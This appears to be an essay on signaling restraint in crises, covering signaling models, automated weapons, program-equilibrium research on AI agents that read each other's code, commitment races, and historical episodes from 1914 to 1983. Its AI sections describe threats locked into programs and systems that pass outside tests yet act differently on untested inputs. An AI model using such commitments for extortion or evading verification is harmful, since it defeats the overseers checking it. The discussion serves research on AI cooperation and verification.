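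However, the proof assumes that an early war would hurt both types equally. If the loss from such a war were 80 for a restrained Suvia and 10 for an aggressive one, the restrained government would pay up to 80 and the aggressive one still only 60, so a payment of 70 would separate them. Slantchev's mobilization example also relies on a difference between types, because the signal itself costs the weak challenger more. A sunk cost could therefore show restraint if war, or the signal, affected the two types differently enough. But if a decisive advantage were at stake, V_D might be so large that no plausible difference would offset it.

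### Deposits, and learning the sender's type

A reducible cost is a deposit that Suvia recovers by holding back, so it changes Suvia's incentives. In Patell and Guest's version, Suvia loses the deposit if it uses the weapon or if Orland attacks early. Both types hold back if the deposit is at least V_D, the same condition as for a vow.

| Signal | Does Suvia pay m if Orland attacks early? | If Suvia uses the weapon? | If Suvia holds back? | Can it stop an aggressive Suvia? |
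|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | No | Yes | No | Yes, if m is at least V_D |
| Reducible cost | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, if m is at least V_D |
| Sunk cost | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Installment cost | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Patell and Guest consider a deposit, such as assets held in escrow, one of the more promising signals because it does not depend on voters caring about a broken promise. But a deposit of 50 would raise Suvia's loss from an early war from 10 to 60. In equilibrium Orland does not attack Suvia if it has paid the deposit, but a real government could not be sure it would be safe, and an honest one might hesitate to hand over so much.

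Vows and deposits do not normally reveal Suvia's type, because an aggressive Suvia always makes the vow. Refusing would lead to an early war, worth −10. If it makes the vow, it can later either use the weapon or hold back, and holding back is worth 0.

Patell and Guest find one exception. An aggressive government might prefer an early war to completing the weapon and leaving it unused, perhaps because it fears that Orland would build one too. Let r be the loss it expects from leaving the weapon unused. The types can separate, with only the restrained government making the vow, if r is at least c and m is at least V_D + c. In the example, r must be at least 10 and the penalty m at least 60.

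Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, describes a similar pattern in other models, where the greediest states pursue their aims immediately instead of pretending to be friendly. But separation does not necessarily benefit Orland, because it goes to war after learning that Suvia is aggressive. Under pooling, Orland never learns Suvia's type and there is no war.

### When the sender becomes stronger or changes its mind

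Suvia signals now, but Orland worries about what Suvia will do once the weapon is ready. One difficulty, which Patell and Guest call the power-shift problem, is that a penalty that seems large today may mean little to a state that has become much stronger. Foreign governments can usually punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate later, but a dominant Suvia might no longer need their cooperation. Its voters might not object to a broken promise that made Suvia more powerful. Patell and Guest think breaking a vow would still damage Suvia's reputation, but probably too little to make the vow credible on its own.

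The type-shift problem is that the government itself may change. A new leader may be more aggressive, or the same leader may become more ambitious as victory starts to look easy. Let p be the probability that a restrained government has become aggressive by the time the weapon is ready. Patell and Guest reason that waiting then costs Orland p × V_B on average, while attacking early costs c. Orland waits only if

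p ≤ c/V_B.

With c = 10 and V_B = 200, p can be at most 10/200, or 5 percent. The 40 percent threshold in the island crisis came from the same ratio, 40/100. The observer can tolerate less doubt when the feared attack is worse relative to an early war.

Patell and Guest apply this bound to the equilibrium in which both types make a vow, but their argument is missing a step. In that equilibrium, an aggressive government also holds back if it would lose more than it would gain by breaking the vow. If a restrained Suvian leader is replaced by an aggressive one who would gain 50 from using the weapon but lose 60 from breaking the vow, the vow still deters the new leader. The change of leader endangers Orland only if the new leader would gain more than 60.

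So p should be the probability that Suvia's gain from attacking will exceed its penalty when it decides whether to attack. Suppose Orland sees a 10 percent chance of a Suvian leader who would gain 80 and a 2 percent chance of one who would gain 200. With a penalty of 60, either leader would attack, so the chance of an attack is 12 percent and Orland strikes first. With a penalty of 100, only the second would, so the chance falls to 2 percent and Orland waits. A larger penalty can therefore compensate for some uncertainty about future leaders.

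The power-shift problem arises from the same comparison of gain and penalty. If Suvia's economy doubled and a penalty of 100 felt like 50, the leader who would gain 80 would attack after all, and p would return to 12 percent.

Orland's uncertainty about the weapon makes restraint easier to signal. If Orland thinks the weapon has only a 30 percent chance of working, Orland can tolerate an almost 17 percent chance that Suvia would use a working one, because 30 percent of 17 percent is about 5 percent. Patell and Guest consider such uncertainty realistic. They also note that a promise may need to last only until the other side catches up.

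### A machine does not feel the penalty

The same bound applies to delegated decisions, though this is an inference from Patell and Guest's model and not one of their results. Let p now be the probability that Suvia's automated system will malfunction and attack although the government wants peace. A larger penalty, whether a lost election, a forfeited deposit or a damaged reputation, does not make a malfunctioning system less likely to attack. If Orland thinks p is greater than c/V_B, no tying-hands cost can persuade it to wait.

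How reliable the machine must be depends on how harmful an attack would be relative to an early war. In the island crisis, where c/V_B is 40 percent, Orland's doubts about the government meant it could tolerate a machine risk of only 10 percent. A vow large enough to deter even an aggressive government would remove Orland's worry about a deliberate attack and raise that limit to 40 percent. But where an attack would cause a loss of 200 and an early war a loss of 10, the limit would be 5 percent even if Orland trusted the government completely.

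A penalty can still affect the machine indirectly. If Suvia is penalized for every attack, including accidental ones, its government has a reason to test the software, narrow the firing rule and keep a supervisor at the controls. The relevant p is the risk that Orland thinks remains after these precautions.

Penalizing Suvia for accidents also gives the vow an expected loss for an honest government. With a 3 percent chance of an accident and a penalty of 60, a restrained Suvia expects to lose 1.8, much less than the 10 it would lose in an early war. With a penalty of 500, it expects to lose 15, so it would refuse the vow. Suvia could ask for an exemption for accidents, but then an aggressive government could attack deliberately and blame the software.

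A government has little time to become stronger or change its aims during a six-hour crisis, but software may behave differently as soon as an alert begins.

### Why threats are easier to believe

Patell and Guest's results depend on a decisive advantage, but Yoder argues that signaling restraint is harder than signaling resolve in more ordinary rivalries too. Yoder compares reassurance, in which states try to show that their goals are compatible, with coercive bargaining, in which they exaggerate their differences to win concessions.

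A rising state has good reason to cooperate while it is weak, whatever it plans to do later, so its cooperation is poor evidence of future restraint. American observers faced this problem with China in the early 2000s. China had shown little sign of wanting to overturn the existing order, but even a hostile China would have behaved well to avoid being contained. A rising state's threats are easier to believe, because it will be more willing to fight as it grows stronger.

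Signaling restraint also tends to hurt honest governments. A government that means to fight loses nothing by vowing to do so, and if it sends troops, it can use them in the war. But if Suvia moves its missiles to the far side of the country, it may reassure Orland while exposing itself to another neighbor. An honest Suvia may therefore offer only small gestures, which an aggressive Suvia can easily copy.

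In Fearon's model, leaders do better by tying their hands, but Yoder finds few ways to do this that promise restraint without burdening an honest government. A leader could publicly embrace pacifism, but that would also make it harder to respond to a third country. Voters are often hawkish and may not mind if a leader breaks a promise to a rival. Survey experiments have produced mixed results on whether voters punish broken assurances at all. Allies might punish a leader whose attack breaks an assurance, but only if they disapprove of the attack and can manage without the alliance.

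An honest state could try to signal restraint by buying only defensive weapons. According to Yoder, this requires no sacrifice only when defensive weapons are more efficient than offensive ones and outsiders can tell them apart. But under those conditions many aggressive states would also buy defensive weapons, so outsiders would learn little from the choice. Suvia's batteries do not meet the conditions, because they can both shoot down incoming missiles and hit the bases that launched them.

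Orland may also not know which dispute Suvia's behavior is about. Yoder gives the example of Nazi Germany, which claimed in the 1930s that it wanted only to reunite ethnic Germans. A state can also overestimate how much another state's goals conflict with its own. In the late nineteenth century the United States quarreled with Britain over the Western Hemisphere, but their goals were largely compatible on the issues that mattered most to Britain.

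States making threats have more reason to be honest about their priorities than states promising restraint. In the 1960s, the United States acknowledged that it would back down over Czechoslovakia, which made its commitment to Berlin more believable. Suvia, by contrast, could say that its batteries are there to stop smugglers' drones, and Orland couldn't check this if it can't read the firing rule.

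Yoder compares honest governments' costs using the signals that scholars have described, and acknowledges that how often states use each kind is an empirical question. Yoder also concludes that reassurance is harder on balance, not impossible. For example, Yoder suggests that an observer could apply limited pressure regardless of how the sender behaves. An aggressive sender would then gain less by pretending to be friendly, so good behavior would be somewhat more informative.

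### Signals that depend on people being in danger

Some signals work because they put people at risk. A tripwire force, for example, is a small group of soldiers stationed near an adversary. It is too weak to win, but if the adversary killed its members, their country would almost certainly enter the war. Sterbenz and Trager (2019), in *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats*, argue that autonomous weapons will make some signals of this kind unavailable.

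Sterbenz and Trager expect this mainly when a strong state confronts a weak one. The strong state can fight with machines and suffer few losses, so its leaders will think it excessive to put soldiers in danger just to make a point. Its threats remain believable because it can easily carry them out. They note that the United States conducted 568 drone strikes between 2002 and 2015 without losing a pilot.

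When both sides can devastate each other, Sterbenz and Trager expect risking soldiers' lives to be a stronger signal than moving a few inexpensive machines, which proves little about a government's willingness to endure a terrible war. If Suvia and Orland are about equally powerful, they may keep using soldiers as tripwires even when machines could do the soldiers' other work.

Sterbenz and Trager discuss threats, but exposing one's own people might also show restraint. Quek describes President Kennedy's announcement that military families were being evacuated from the US base at Guantanamo when he imposed the naval blockade of Cuba on October 22, 1962. Moving them to safety made a war less costly for the United States and its threat more believable. Shortly before he proposed a settlement on October 26, Khrushchev also received a Soviet intelligence report that American hospitals had been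 ordered to prepare for casualties.

If evacuating families suggests that a government is ready to fight, leaving them in place may suggest that it is not planning to. This is an inference from Quek's example, and an aggressive state might leave some families behind to preserve surprise. Orland could still learn something by watching whether Suvian officers sent their children inland, but it would lose that clue if the battery were unmanned.

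Weapons that lower the cost of war may also turn a restrained government into an aggressive one. In Sterbenz and Trager's account, a state is willing to fight if its chance of winning, multiplied by the value of what it would win, exceeds the cost of war. Suppose Suvia has a 50 percent chance of winning an island worth 30. If war costs 20, Suvia expects to lose 5 by fighting and stays at peace. If automated weapons reduce the cost to 10, it expects to gain 5. Orland now has reason to fear Suvia, even though Suvia wants the island no more than before.

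The effect should be smaller between equals, because machines at the front do not protect the cities behind them. But cheaper weapons could make Orland harder to reassure. If they reduced Orland's losses in an early war from 10 to 5, while its losses from a Suvian attack stayed at 200, the highest chance of attack it could tolerate would fall from 5 percent to 2.5 percent.

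## Models of agents that can read each other's code

So far, the observer has seen the sender's system poorly or not at all. Computer scientists and economists have studied the opposite case, in which each side reads the other's full program before anyone acts. This makes restraint possible even between players who would otherwise attack each other, but it also allows some unpleasant bargains.

Suppose Orland automates its missiles too, and each government submits a program that will either hold fire or strike. The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal.

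| | Orland holds | Orland strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **Suvia holds** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Suvia strikes** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the earlier game, Orland was willing to stand down once it could see a Restrained system. In this game, if Orland sees that Suvia will certainly hold, it earns 3 by striking and 2 by holding. Suvia therefore needs a program whose restraint depends on Orland's restraint.

### Programs that recognize their own copies

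Suvia could submit a program that holds if the other program is identical to it and strikes otherwise. If Orland submits the same program, both hold and earn 2. If Orland submits anything else, Suvia's program strikes and Orland earns at most 1, so neither side gains by switching. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied such outcomes in 2004 under the name program equilibrium, though *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces this program back to 1984.

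Tennenholtz also proved a more general theorem, which *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) restates. Program equilibria can produce any payoffs the players could reach by acting independently, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure against an opponent trying to hurt it. In the table, that minimum is 1.

As with readable contracts, the bargain can be unfair. If the two programs agree that Orland always holds while Suvia strikes 40 percent of the time, Suvia averages 2.4 and Orland 1.2. Orland accepts this because any other program would earn it at most 1. The worst outcome, in which both sides strike, also remains possible, because *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves that every pure-strategy equilibrium of the original game survives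 however much the programs can see.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls the copy-recognizing program CliqueBot, because it cooperates only with a clique of identical programs. Two CliqueBots whose code differs even trivially will attack each other. If Suvia installed a security patch and Orland did not, the programs would start a war that both governments built them to avoid. Engineers could give each program a list of acceptable partners, but they would have to work out in advance which programs belong on it.

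### Proofs and simulations

Barasz and colleagues fix this with a program called FairBot, which looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Nobody can exploit FairBot as long as its system of logic proves only true statements.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a system of logic that can prove "if this statement has a proof, it is true" can also prove the statement itself. Take the statement "both FairBots cooperate". If it had a proof, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The system can verify that reasoning, so it can prove the statement. Both programs find the proof and cooperate, even if they are written in different programming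 languages.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, which Barasz and colleagues consider a waste. Their PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other program would cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. It therefore cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but defects against a program that always cooperates. Its two conditions resemble Schelling's pairing of assurances with threats.

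Duclaux and colleagues showed that when a suspicious program meets a trusting one, the suspicious program strikes and the trusting program holds. The suspicious program strikes unless it can prove that the other will hold, and the trusting program holds unless it can prove that the other will strike. Swapping "hold" and "strike" turns each program into the other, and the system of logic treats the two words alike, so the programs must make opposite choices. The suspicious program never holds against one that strikes it, so it must be the one that strikes.

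Proofs may be impossible to find when the other program is a large neural network, as Cooper and colleagues point out. A program can instead simulate its opponent and copy what the opponent does, but two programs that simulate each other never finish. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) treats a program that never stops as having chosen some default action, such as defection, which would be a dangerous default for a missile battery.

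Caspar Oesterheld found a better solution in 2019. His program cooperates without running a simulation some small fraction of the time, say 5 percent, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies its move. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations ends after 19 steps on average, when one program cooperates without simulating the other. Every program earlier in the chain then cooperates too. If Orland submitted a program that always strikes, Suvia's program would still cooperate 5 percent of the time, and Orland would earn (0.05 × 3) + (0.95 × 1) = 1.1 on average, well below the 2 it gets from cooperating.

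With three countries, each program would have to simulate two others, each of which would simulate two more, and the calculation might never end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same random numbers, which determine how deep the simulations go. They also prove that without these shared numbers, simulation cannot achieve every outcome covered by Tennenholtz's theorem.

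### Commitments that depend on other commitments

*Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2007) extended the idea from programs to contracts, advertisements and hired lawyers. Conditional promises can easily contradict each other. If two shops each advertise that they will undercut the other by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by making each commitment depend on the other side's commitment rather than on its final action.

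In one example, a divorcing couple can hire tough lawyers, who always fight, or flexible lawyers, who cooperate only with other flexible lawyers. The lawyers know which kind they are facing. Each spouse does at least as well with a flexible lawyer as with any alternative, whatever the other spouse does, so a couple who would have fought without lawyers reach a settlement.

In general, commitments can make any two-player game efficient, meaning that no other outcome would be better for both players. Committing is voluntary, and each player still gets at least what it could secure alone. The players can also share the chance of winning a prize that only one of them can have. Suppose two firms are deciding whether to enter a market where a lone entrant earns 10, two entrants earn 1 each, and a firm that stays out earns nothing. If the firms decide independently and enter with the same probability,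 they can average at most about 2.8 each. A fair lottery for the right to enter gives them an average of 5 each.

In the lottery, each firm's commitment includes a plan and a random number. If the plans match, the sum of the two numbers determines the winner, and neither firm can bias the result by changing its own number. If the plans differ, each firm does whatever hurts the other most. Suvia and Orland could settle their dispute over the island this way, but they would first have to agree on the same lottery. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme requires substantial coordination.

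### How much each side has to see

Wärneryd (2014), in *Observable Strategies, Commitments, and Contracts*, tested the intuition that players will cooperate if they can see each other's strategies, and found that perfect visibility is not well defined. Suppose a list contains every possible strategy, and each one specifies what to do against every strategy on the list. It is then possible to construct a strategy that, against each one listed, does the opposite of what that one does against itself. This new strategy differs from every strategy on the list, so the list was not complete. Restricting players to computer programs avoids the paradox, because programs cannot express every conceivable strategy.

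Wärneryd then showed that players can sustain cooperation with only coarse information about each other's strategies. Strategies fall into a peaceful group, whose members hold their fire against anyone in that group, and a hostile group, whose members strike them. Each player sees only which group the other's strategy belongs to. A strategy that holds fire against the peaceful group and strikes the hostile group can sustain cooperation, because a player who planned to strike a peaceful one would be in the hostile group and provoke a strike in return. Orland would therefore need to know only whether Suvia's system holds its fire against a system that does the same.

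However, Orland must be able to rely on that one fact. Duclaux and colleagues proved that if both players can swap their programs for others that look the same from outside but behave however their owners like, the pure-strategy outcomes are the same as if neither player could see the other's program. Suvia and Orland would then both strike. Outside testing has this weakness, because a program can pass every test and still behave differently on inputs the tester did not try.

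Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations of eight simple programs that received partial information about their opponents. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removed. When programs required 80 percent confidence before cooperating, no program cooperated at 47 percent transparency, but every population settled on full cooperation at 48 percent. When programs required only 50 percent confidence, 14 percent transparency was enough, but programs that required certainty needed full transparency. The exact pattern depends on the outcomes the researchers assumed for two matchups, which nobody has proved.

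Systems that learn their behavior also face a threshold. In the model of Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, each player adjusts a number that makes it more or less cooperative, and its behavior also responds to the other player's number. Let γ be the strength of this response relative to the player's response to its own number. Starting from an even chance of cooperating, selfish learning moves toward cooperation only if

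γ > (T + P − R − S)/(R + T − P − S).

R is the payoff from mutual cooperation, P from mutual defection, T from betraying a cooperator and S from cooperating and being betrayed. In the Suvian table these are 2, 1, 3 and 0, so γ must exceed 2/4, or one half. Becoming more peaceful makes a player easier to exploit and is worthwhile only if the other player becomes sufficiently more peaceful in response. In experiments by Todorov and colleagues, neural networks did not reliably learn this responsiveness from scratch.

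### How AI systems might commit

Code that everyone can read is only one way AI systems might make credible commitments. Leskelä compares several in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems.

| Mechanism | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent design | Systems inspect each other's inner workings | Systems produced by machine learning may be as hard to read as brains |
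| Central arbitrator | A much more powerful system checks everyone's intentions | It would be expensive, and might not understand them either |
| Trust network | Two strangers rely on a third party they both trust | Some trust must already exist |
| Automatic device | A simple machine reacts in a predictable way | It cannot carry out complicated bargains, and its owner may find a way around it |
| Delegation | An agent with different incentives does the bargaining | The agent may be as opaque as its employer |
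| Repetition | Breaking a promise spoils future dealings | Promises mean less when the stakes are high enough to end the relationship |

Leskelä argues that cooperative commitments may be easier to verify than threats. A kidnapper can't hire a lawyer to write an enforceable contract to kill the hostages, and the victim of a threat has little reason to help prove that it is genuine. But Orland would gladly help verify that Suvia is restrained. This advantage of restraint is missing from Yoder's comparison of how much each signal burdens an honest sender. Leskelä makes an exception for simple automatic devices, which suit destructive threats well.

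The mathematical models usually have players choose complete programs at the same time. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, June 2026), published by the same group, lets them commit gradually. Before bargaining begins, an agent can commit to a constraint on its future program, such as never accepting less than half of a disputed resource. It can also open or close the channels through which it learns of the other side's commitments, or spend the time thinking and developing better ways to commit. Suvia might first prove only that its batteries cannot hit targets on Orland's mainland, and leave the rest of their firing rule for later.

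In DiGiovanni's model, an agent has to make its constraints verifiable to the other side. DiGiovanni assumes that it can do so and that its commitments are fully credible, so the model describes how agents might use verification but not how verification would work. DiGiovanni does not assume that the agents reach an equilibrium, so they may lock in incompatible demands and end up fighting.

### Threats, races and mistakes

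The main objection to giving machines this ability is that Suvia could use it for threats as easily as for promises. Suvia could submit a program that strikes unless Orland gives up the island. If Orland can read the program and Suvia can no longer change it, Orland may have to give in. Better assurances can also make extortion more profitable. A criminal who locks a hospital's files will collect more ransoms if he can prove that paying will unlock them.

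If Suvia gains by committing to its demands first, so does Orland. Each side then has a reason to lock in its demands before it has read the other's program, or even thought carefully about its own. AI safety researchers call this a commitment race. Suppose Suvia commits to taking 70 percent of the fishing grounds around the island at the same moment that Orland commits to taking 50 percent. Their programs will fight, even if both governments would have preferred either division to a war.

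Conditional programs can reduce this danger. For example, Suvia's program could demand 70 percent only from an opponent that would accept 30. DiGiovanni also describes an agent that refuses to look at the other side's commitments until it can make a sophisticated commitment of its own, so the other side gains nothing by rushing to commit. But the other side may also refuse to look, and then the two would be opaque to each other again, this time by choice.

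An irrevocable commitment also prevents its author from correcting mistakes. Leskelä points to Cold War false alarms in which unusual weather nearly led to missile launches. An irrevocable threat could turn such an error into a war. An irrevocable promise of restraint is less dangerous to others, but it could leave Suvia defenseless against a weapon its programmers had not imagined. Suvia would therefore want to keep an override, which would give Orland a reason to doubt the promise.

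### Reading a neural network

All of this assumes that reading a program reveals what it will do. That is roughly true of short programs written by people. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave language models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best of the twelve models, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names, and 84 percent when they scrambled every name in the code. Newer models would probably do better. But these strategies came from a public library, and the people who wrote them had no reason to hide how they worked.

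A neural network is also a program, and Suvia could hand over all of the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its responses. Unlike ordinary code, the weights do not contain a firing rule that a person could read. Leskelä compares the problem to understanding the roundworm *C. elegans*, whose 302 neurons scientists have mapped but still cannot fully explain. The comparison is imperfect because Orland would have every weight, while the worm's map shows which neurons connect but not how strongly.

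With the weights, Orland could run the network and see how it responds to any particular radar picture, but it could not test every picture. Even a crude picture of 100 points, each either on or off, has about 10³⁰ versions, which would take about 40 trillion years to test at a billion per second. So Orland would need a general argument that the network holds its fire whenever Orland does. Duclaux and colleagues expect help from interpretability research, which tries to work out what the calculations inside a network are doing, but they acknowledge a large gap between their simple programs and real neural networks.

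Disclosure would also be risky for Suvia, because Orland could use its copy of the network to search for flight paths that the batteries fail to recognize. Finding one would be enough to plan an attack, but to be sure of Suvia's restraint, Orland would have to know that the network behaves well on every flight path.

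## Historical cases in which restraint was misread

In a crisis, a government has to guess the payoffs and error rates that game theorists can simply specify, often while its rival's soldiers, railways or computers are doing things the rival's leaders never chose. Five episodes between 1914 and 1988 show how such guesses turned out. For each, the questions are what the sender intended, what the observer saw, and how far delegation, fixed plans or machines explain any difference between the two. Historians still disagree about some of the answers, including whether anyone misread restraint at all.

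### July 1914: a mobilization aimed at one enemy

On July 28, 1914, Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia, a country Russia supported. The Russian foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, wanted to pressure Austria without alarming Austria's ally Germany. He favored a partial mobilization, in which Russia would call up thirteen corps for use against Austria and signal restraint by leaving the troops facing Germany in their barracks.

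Russia's generals had no workable plan for a partial call-up. According to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, Russian planning centered on distance, time and the number of mobilized troops. The army's timetable assumed a war against both Germany and Austria-Hungary. The generals warned that a partial call-up would disrupt it and leave Russia unable to defend its western frontier if Germany then joined the war. Yoder describes this kind of burden on an honest government.

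Tsar Nicholas II approved a general mobilization on July 29, 1914, but withdrew it that evening after a telegram from the German emperor, Wilhelm II, and ordered a partial one instead. The next afternoon his foreign minister, Sazonov, persuaded him to order general mobilization again. On July 31 Nicholas telegraphed Wilhelm that Russia could no longer stop its preparations, but that his troops would do nothing provocative while talks with Austria continued.

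The promise may well have been sincere, because a mobilized Russian army could wait behind its border for weeks. But the German plan called for defeating France before Russia was ready, so each day of Russian mobilization used up time that Germany needed. Germany sent Russia an ultimatum that day and declared war on August 1. When Wilhelm asked on August 1 whether the army could march only east, his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, told him that the deployment could not be improvised.

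Even the partial mobilization had failed to reassure Vienna. According to Rauchensteiner's *The First World War* (2014), the Austrian foreign minister, Leopold Berchtold, thought Austria-Hungary and Germany both had to answer it with complete mobilization. Rauchensteiner blames alliance commitments and deployment plans in which one step always led to another, and commanders' compulsion to act before their enemies did.

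It is less clear that Germany misread Russia. Russia had begun secret military preparations on July 26, some of them in districts facing Germany. The Germans noticed, and they had grounds to doubt that the mobilization would stay partial. Some of them also welcomed the mobilization. Admiral Georg von Müller, who headed the emperor's naval cabinet, wrote in his diary on August 1 that the government had succeeded in making Germany look like the side under attack.

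Whatever Germany believed, Russia could not easily show restraint because it had no plan for mobilizing only part of its forces. A battery with only two modes might be easier for Orland to identify, but it could leave Suvia with a similar problem, because it would have no setting between inaction and full preparation.

### October 1962: routine operations during the Cuban crisis

After American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, President Kennedy chose a naval blockade over an air strike. He was also worried about his own forces, so on October 22 he had the Joint Chiefs of Staff remind the crews of American missiles in Turkey and Italy not to fire without his specific authorization, even if attacked.

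During the Cuban missile crisis, the US Air Force put nuclear warheads on long-range test missiles at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, according to Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993). On October 26, 1962, crews there also launched an unarmed missile over the Pacific, because the test was already scheduled and nobody had thought to cancel it. A Soviet observer who knew about the warheads but not the schedule might have taken the launch for the start of an attack, though there is no evidence that anyone in Moscow did.

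Khrushchev certainly knew about the next incident. On October 27 Charles Maultsby flew a U-2 spy plane toward the North Pole to collect radioactive particles from Soviet nuclear tests. The northern lights interfered with his navigation by the stars, and he strayed over eastern Siberia. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, and American fighters to escort him home. Because of the alert, the American fighters were carrying nuclear air-to-air missiles. Kennedy had tightened control over the missiles in Turkey, but individual pilots controlled these weapons.

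In a letter the next day, Khrushchev asked whether the flight was a provocation and pointed out that Soviet forces could have mistaken the plane for a nuclear bomber. In the same letter, he announced that he would remove the missiles from Cuba. He had noticed that the flight contradicted Kennedy's words, but he still accepted Kennedy's assurance that the United States would not invade the island.

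Washington similarly misread Soviet behavior. Also on October 27, a Soviet battery in Cuba shot down another U-2 and killed its pilot, Rudolf Anderson. Kennedy and his advisers took this for an escalation by the Kremlin, but Soviet officers on the island had given the order without Moscow's permission. Kennedy decided not to retaliate at once, which gave Khrushchev time to answer his offer.

The US Navy planned to drop small practice charges to signal Soviet submarines to surface, and Washington sent Moscow a notice explaining the procedure. The notice reached the Soviet government but not the submarine crews. When charges exploded around the submarine B-59, which carried a nuclear torpedo, its captain thought war might have begun, according to Vadim Orlov, an officer on board. Orlov recalled that the captain ordered the crew to ready the torpedo before other officers calmed him, though other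 veterans have disputed parts of this story.

The submarine case shows what could go wrong if Orland also delegated its decisions to a system that responded only to radar. Suvia might convince every minister in Orland over the hotline, but that would not change what the system did.

### 1983: a computer model and a NATO exercise

By the early 1980s, Soviet leaders feared that the United States was trying to gain the ability to disarm them in a surprise attack. The most detailed American account of this fear is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, declassified in 2015. It describes a computer model that the KGB began using in 1979, called VRYAN, a Russian acronym for "surprise nuclear missile attack".

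The model compared overall Soviet and American power using 40,000 weighted pieces of data, which a KGB unit of about 200 people kept up to date. American power was always set at 100. The KGB's experts thought the Soviet Union would be safe from a first strike at 60, though they preferred 70, and they considered 40 the critical threshold. In 1984 the model put Soviet power at 45.

KGB analysts assumed that the United States might attack if it ever gained decisive superiority. The model reportedly used data on the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. If so, American restraint would have done little to change the score, and a growing economy would have made the United States look more dangerous every year, even under a president who sincerely wanted peace.

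The Advisory Board found no evidence that the Politburo, the Soviet Union's top decision-making body, had tied the model to any war plan. However, it thought Soviet leaders, most of them trained as engineers, may have found a numerical answer especially persuasive.

KGB officers abroad had orders to look for signs of an attack. In February 1983 Moscow told stations in NATO countries to report every two weeks, even if they had nothing new. Officers in London doubted that an attack was coming but sent alarming material anyway. In March 1984 they forwarded a British newspaper story about a cruise missile exercise and labeled it "of strategic importance". They also reported a local campaign for blood donors, because Moscow had listed blood drives as a possible preparation for war. Moscow praised that report as especially interesting.

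Some invented numbers show how selective reporting can mislead an observer. Suppose Moscow thought there was a 10 percent chance that NATO was preparing to attack. It expected its officers in London to send an alarming report 99 percent of the time if this was true and 20 percent if it was false. One such report would then raise Moscow's estimate to about 35 percent. If the officers actually sent alarming reports 90 percent of the time in peacetime, the estimate should have risen only to 11 percent. Moscow would have underestimated the observation noise, which its own demands had increased.

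In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff practiced the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. That year they used new message formats and simulated a move from normal readiness to a general alert. Some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads. Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert, and Soviet forces moved nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage to the units that would use them. Many aircraft stopped flying from November 4 to 10, probably to keep them ready for combat.

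*The War Scare That Wasn't* (Simon Miles, 2020) uses archives from the former Soviet Union and its Warsaw Pact allies to challenge the idea that Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise, nearly led to war. Miles's account and the one he disputes differ even on basic facts.

| | Advisory Board | Miles |
|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Secret intelligence and more than 75 interviews with American and British officials | Warsaw Pact documents and the recollections of Soviet officials |
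| The computer project in 1983 | In use, with reportedly monthly reports to the Politburo | Still in development, with no final list of indicators until 1986 |
| End of the Soviet alert | By November 11, the last day of the exercise | November 9, the day the exercise turned to nuclear use |
| Soviet view of the exercise | Genuine worry, though its depth is hard to gauge | Wariness, but no belief that an attack was coming |

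Miles cites a KGB official who said a month before the exercise that the central decisions about the computer project "have yet to be taken". An August 1984 note by East Germany's security service (Stasi, 1984) also describes consultations with KGB experts on what it calls the RYAN "problem". The two accounts may partly describe different things, since the KGB could have had a working model of national power in 1979 while still developing a system to detect preparations for an attack.

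Miles's evidence is strongest on the Soviet leadership. The Politburo discussed only domestic matters when it met on November 15, although it had held an emergency meeting after a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner in September. Several officials who would have known about a war scare later denied there had been one. An East German military summary of the planned exercise stated that the exercise's scenario "does not reflect NATO's actual assessment of the international situation". Soviet officers were monitoring NATO's nuclear communications and believed they would recognize a real order to fire.

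This leaves open what commanders closer to the front believed. The National Security Archive (2025), a research organization in Washington, republished a memorandum by Leonard Perroots, a senior American air intelligence officer in Europe during the exercise. Perroots reported that the alert of the Soviet 4th Air Army in Poland "included preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". In its reply, the CIA called the episode worrisome. The State Department later removed these documents from its official history without explanation.

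The available evidence is consistent with the Kremlin not expecting an attack while some air units prepared for one. Those preparations could have been dangerous if the United States had responded in kind. Perroots advised against raising American readiness, and the Advisory Board credited the officers in charge with acting correctly "out of instinct, not informed guidance".

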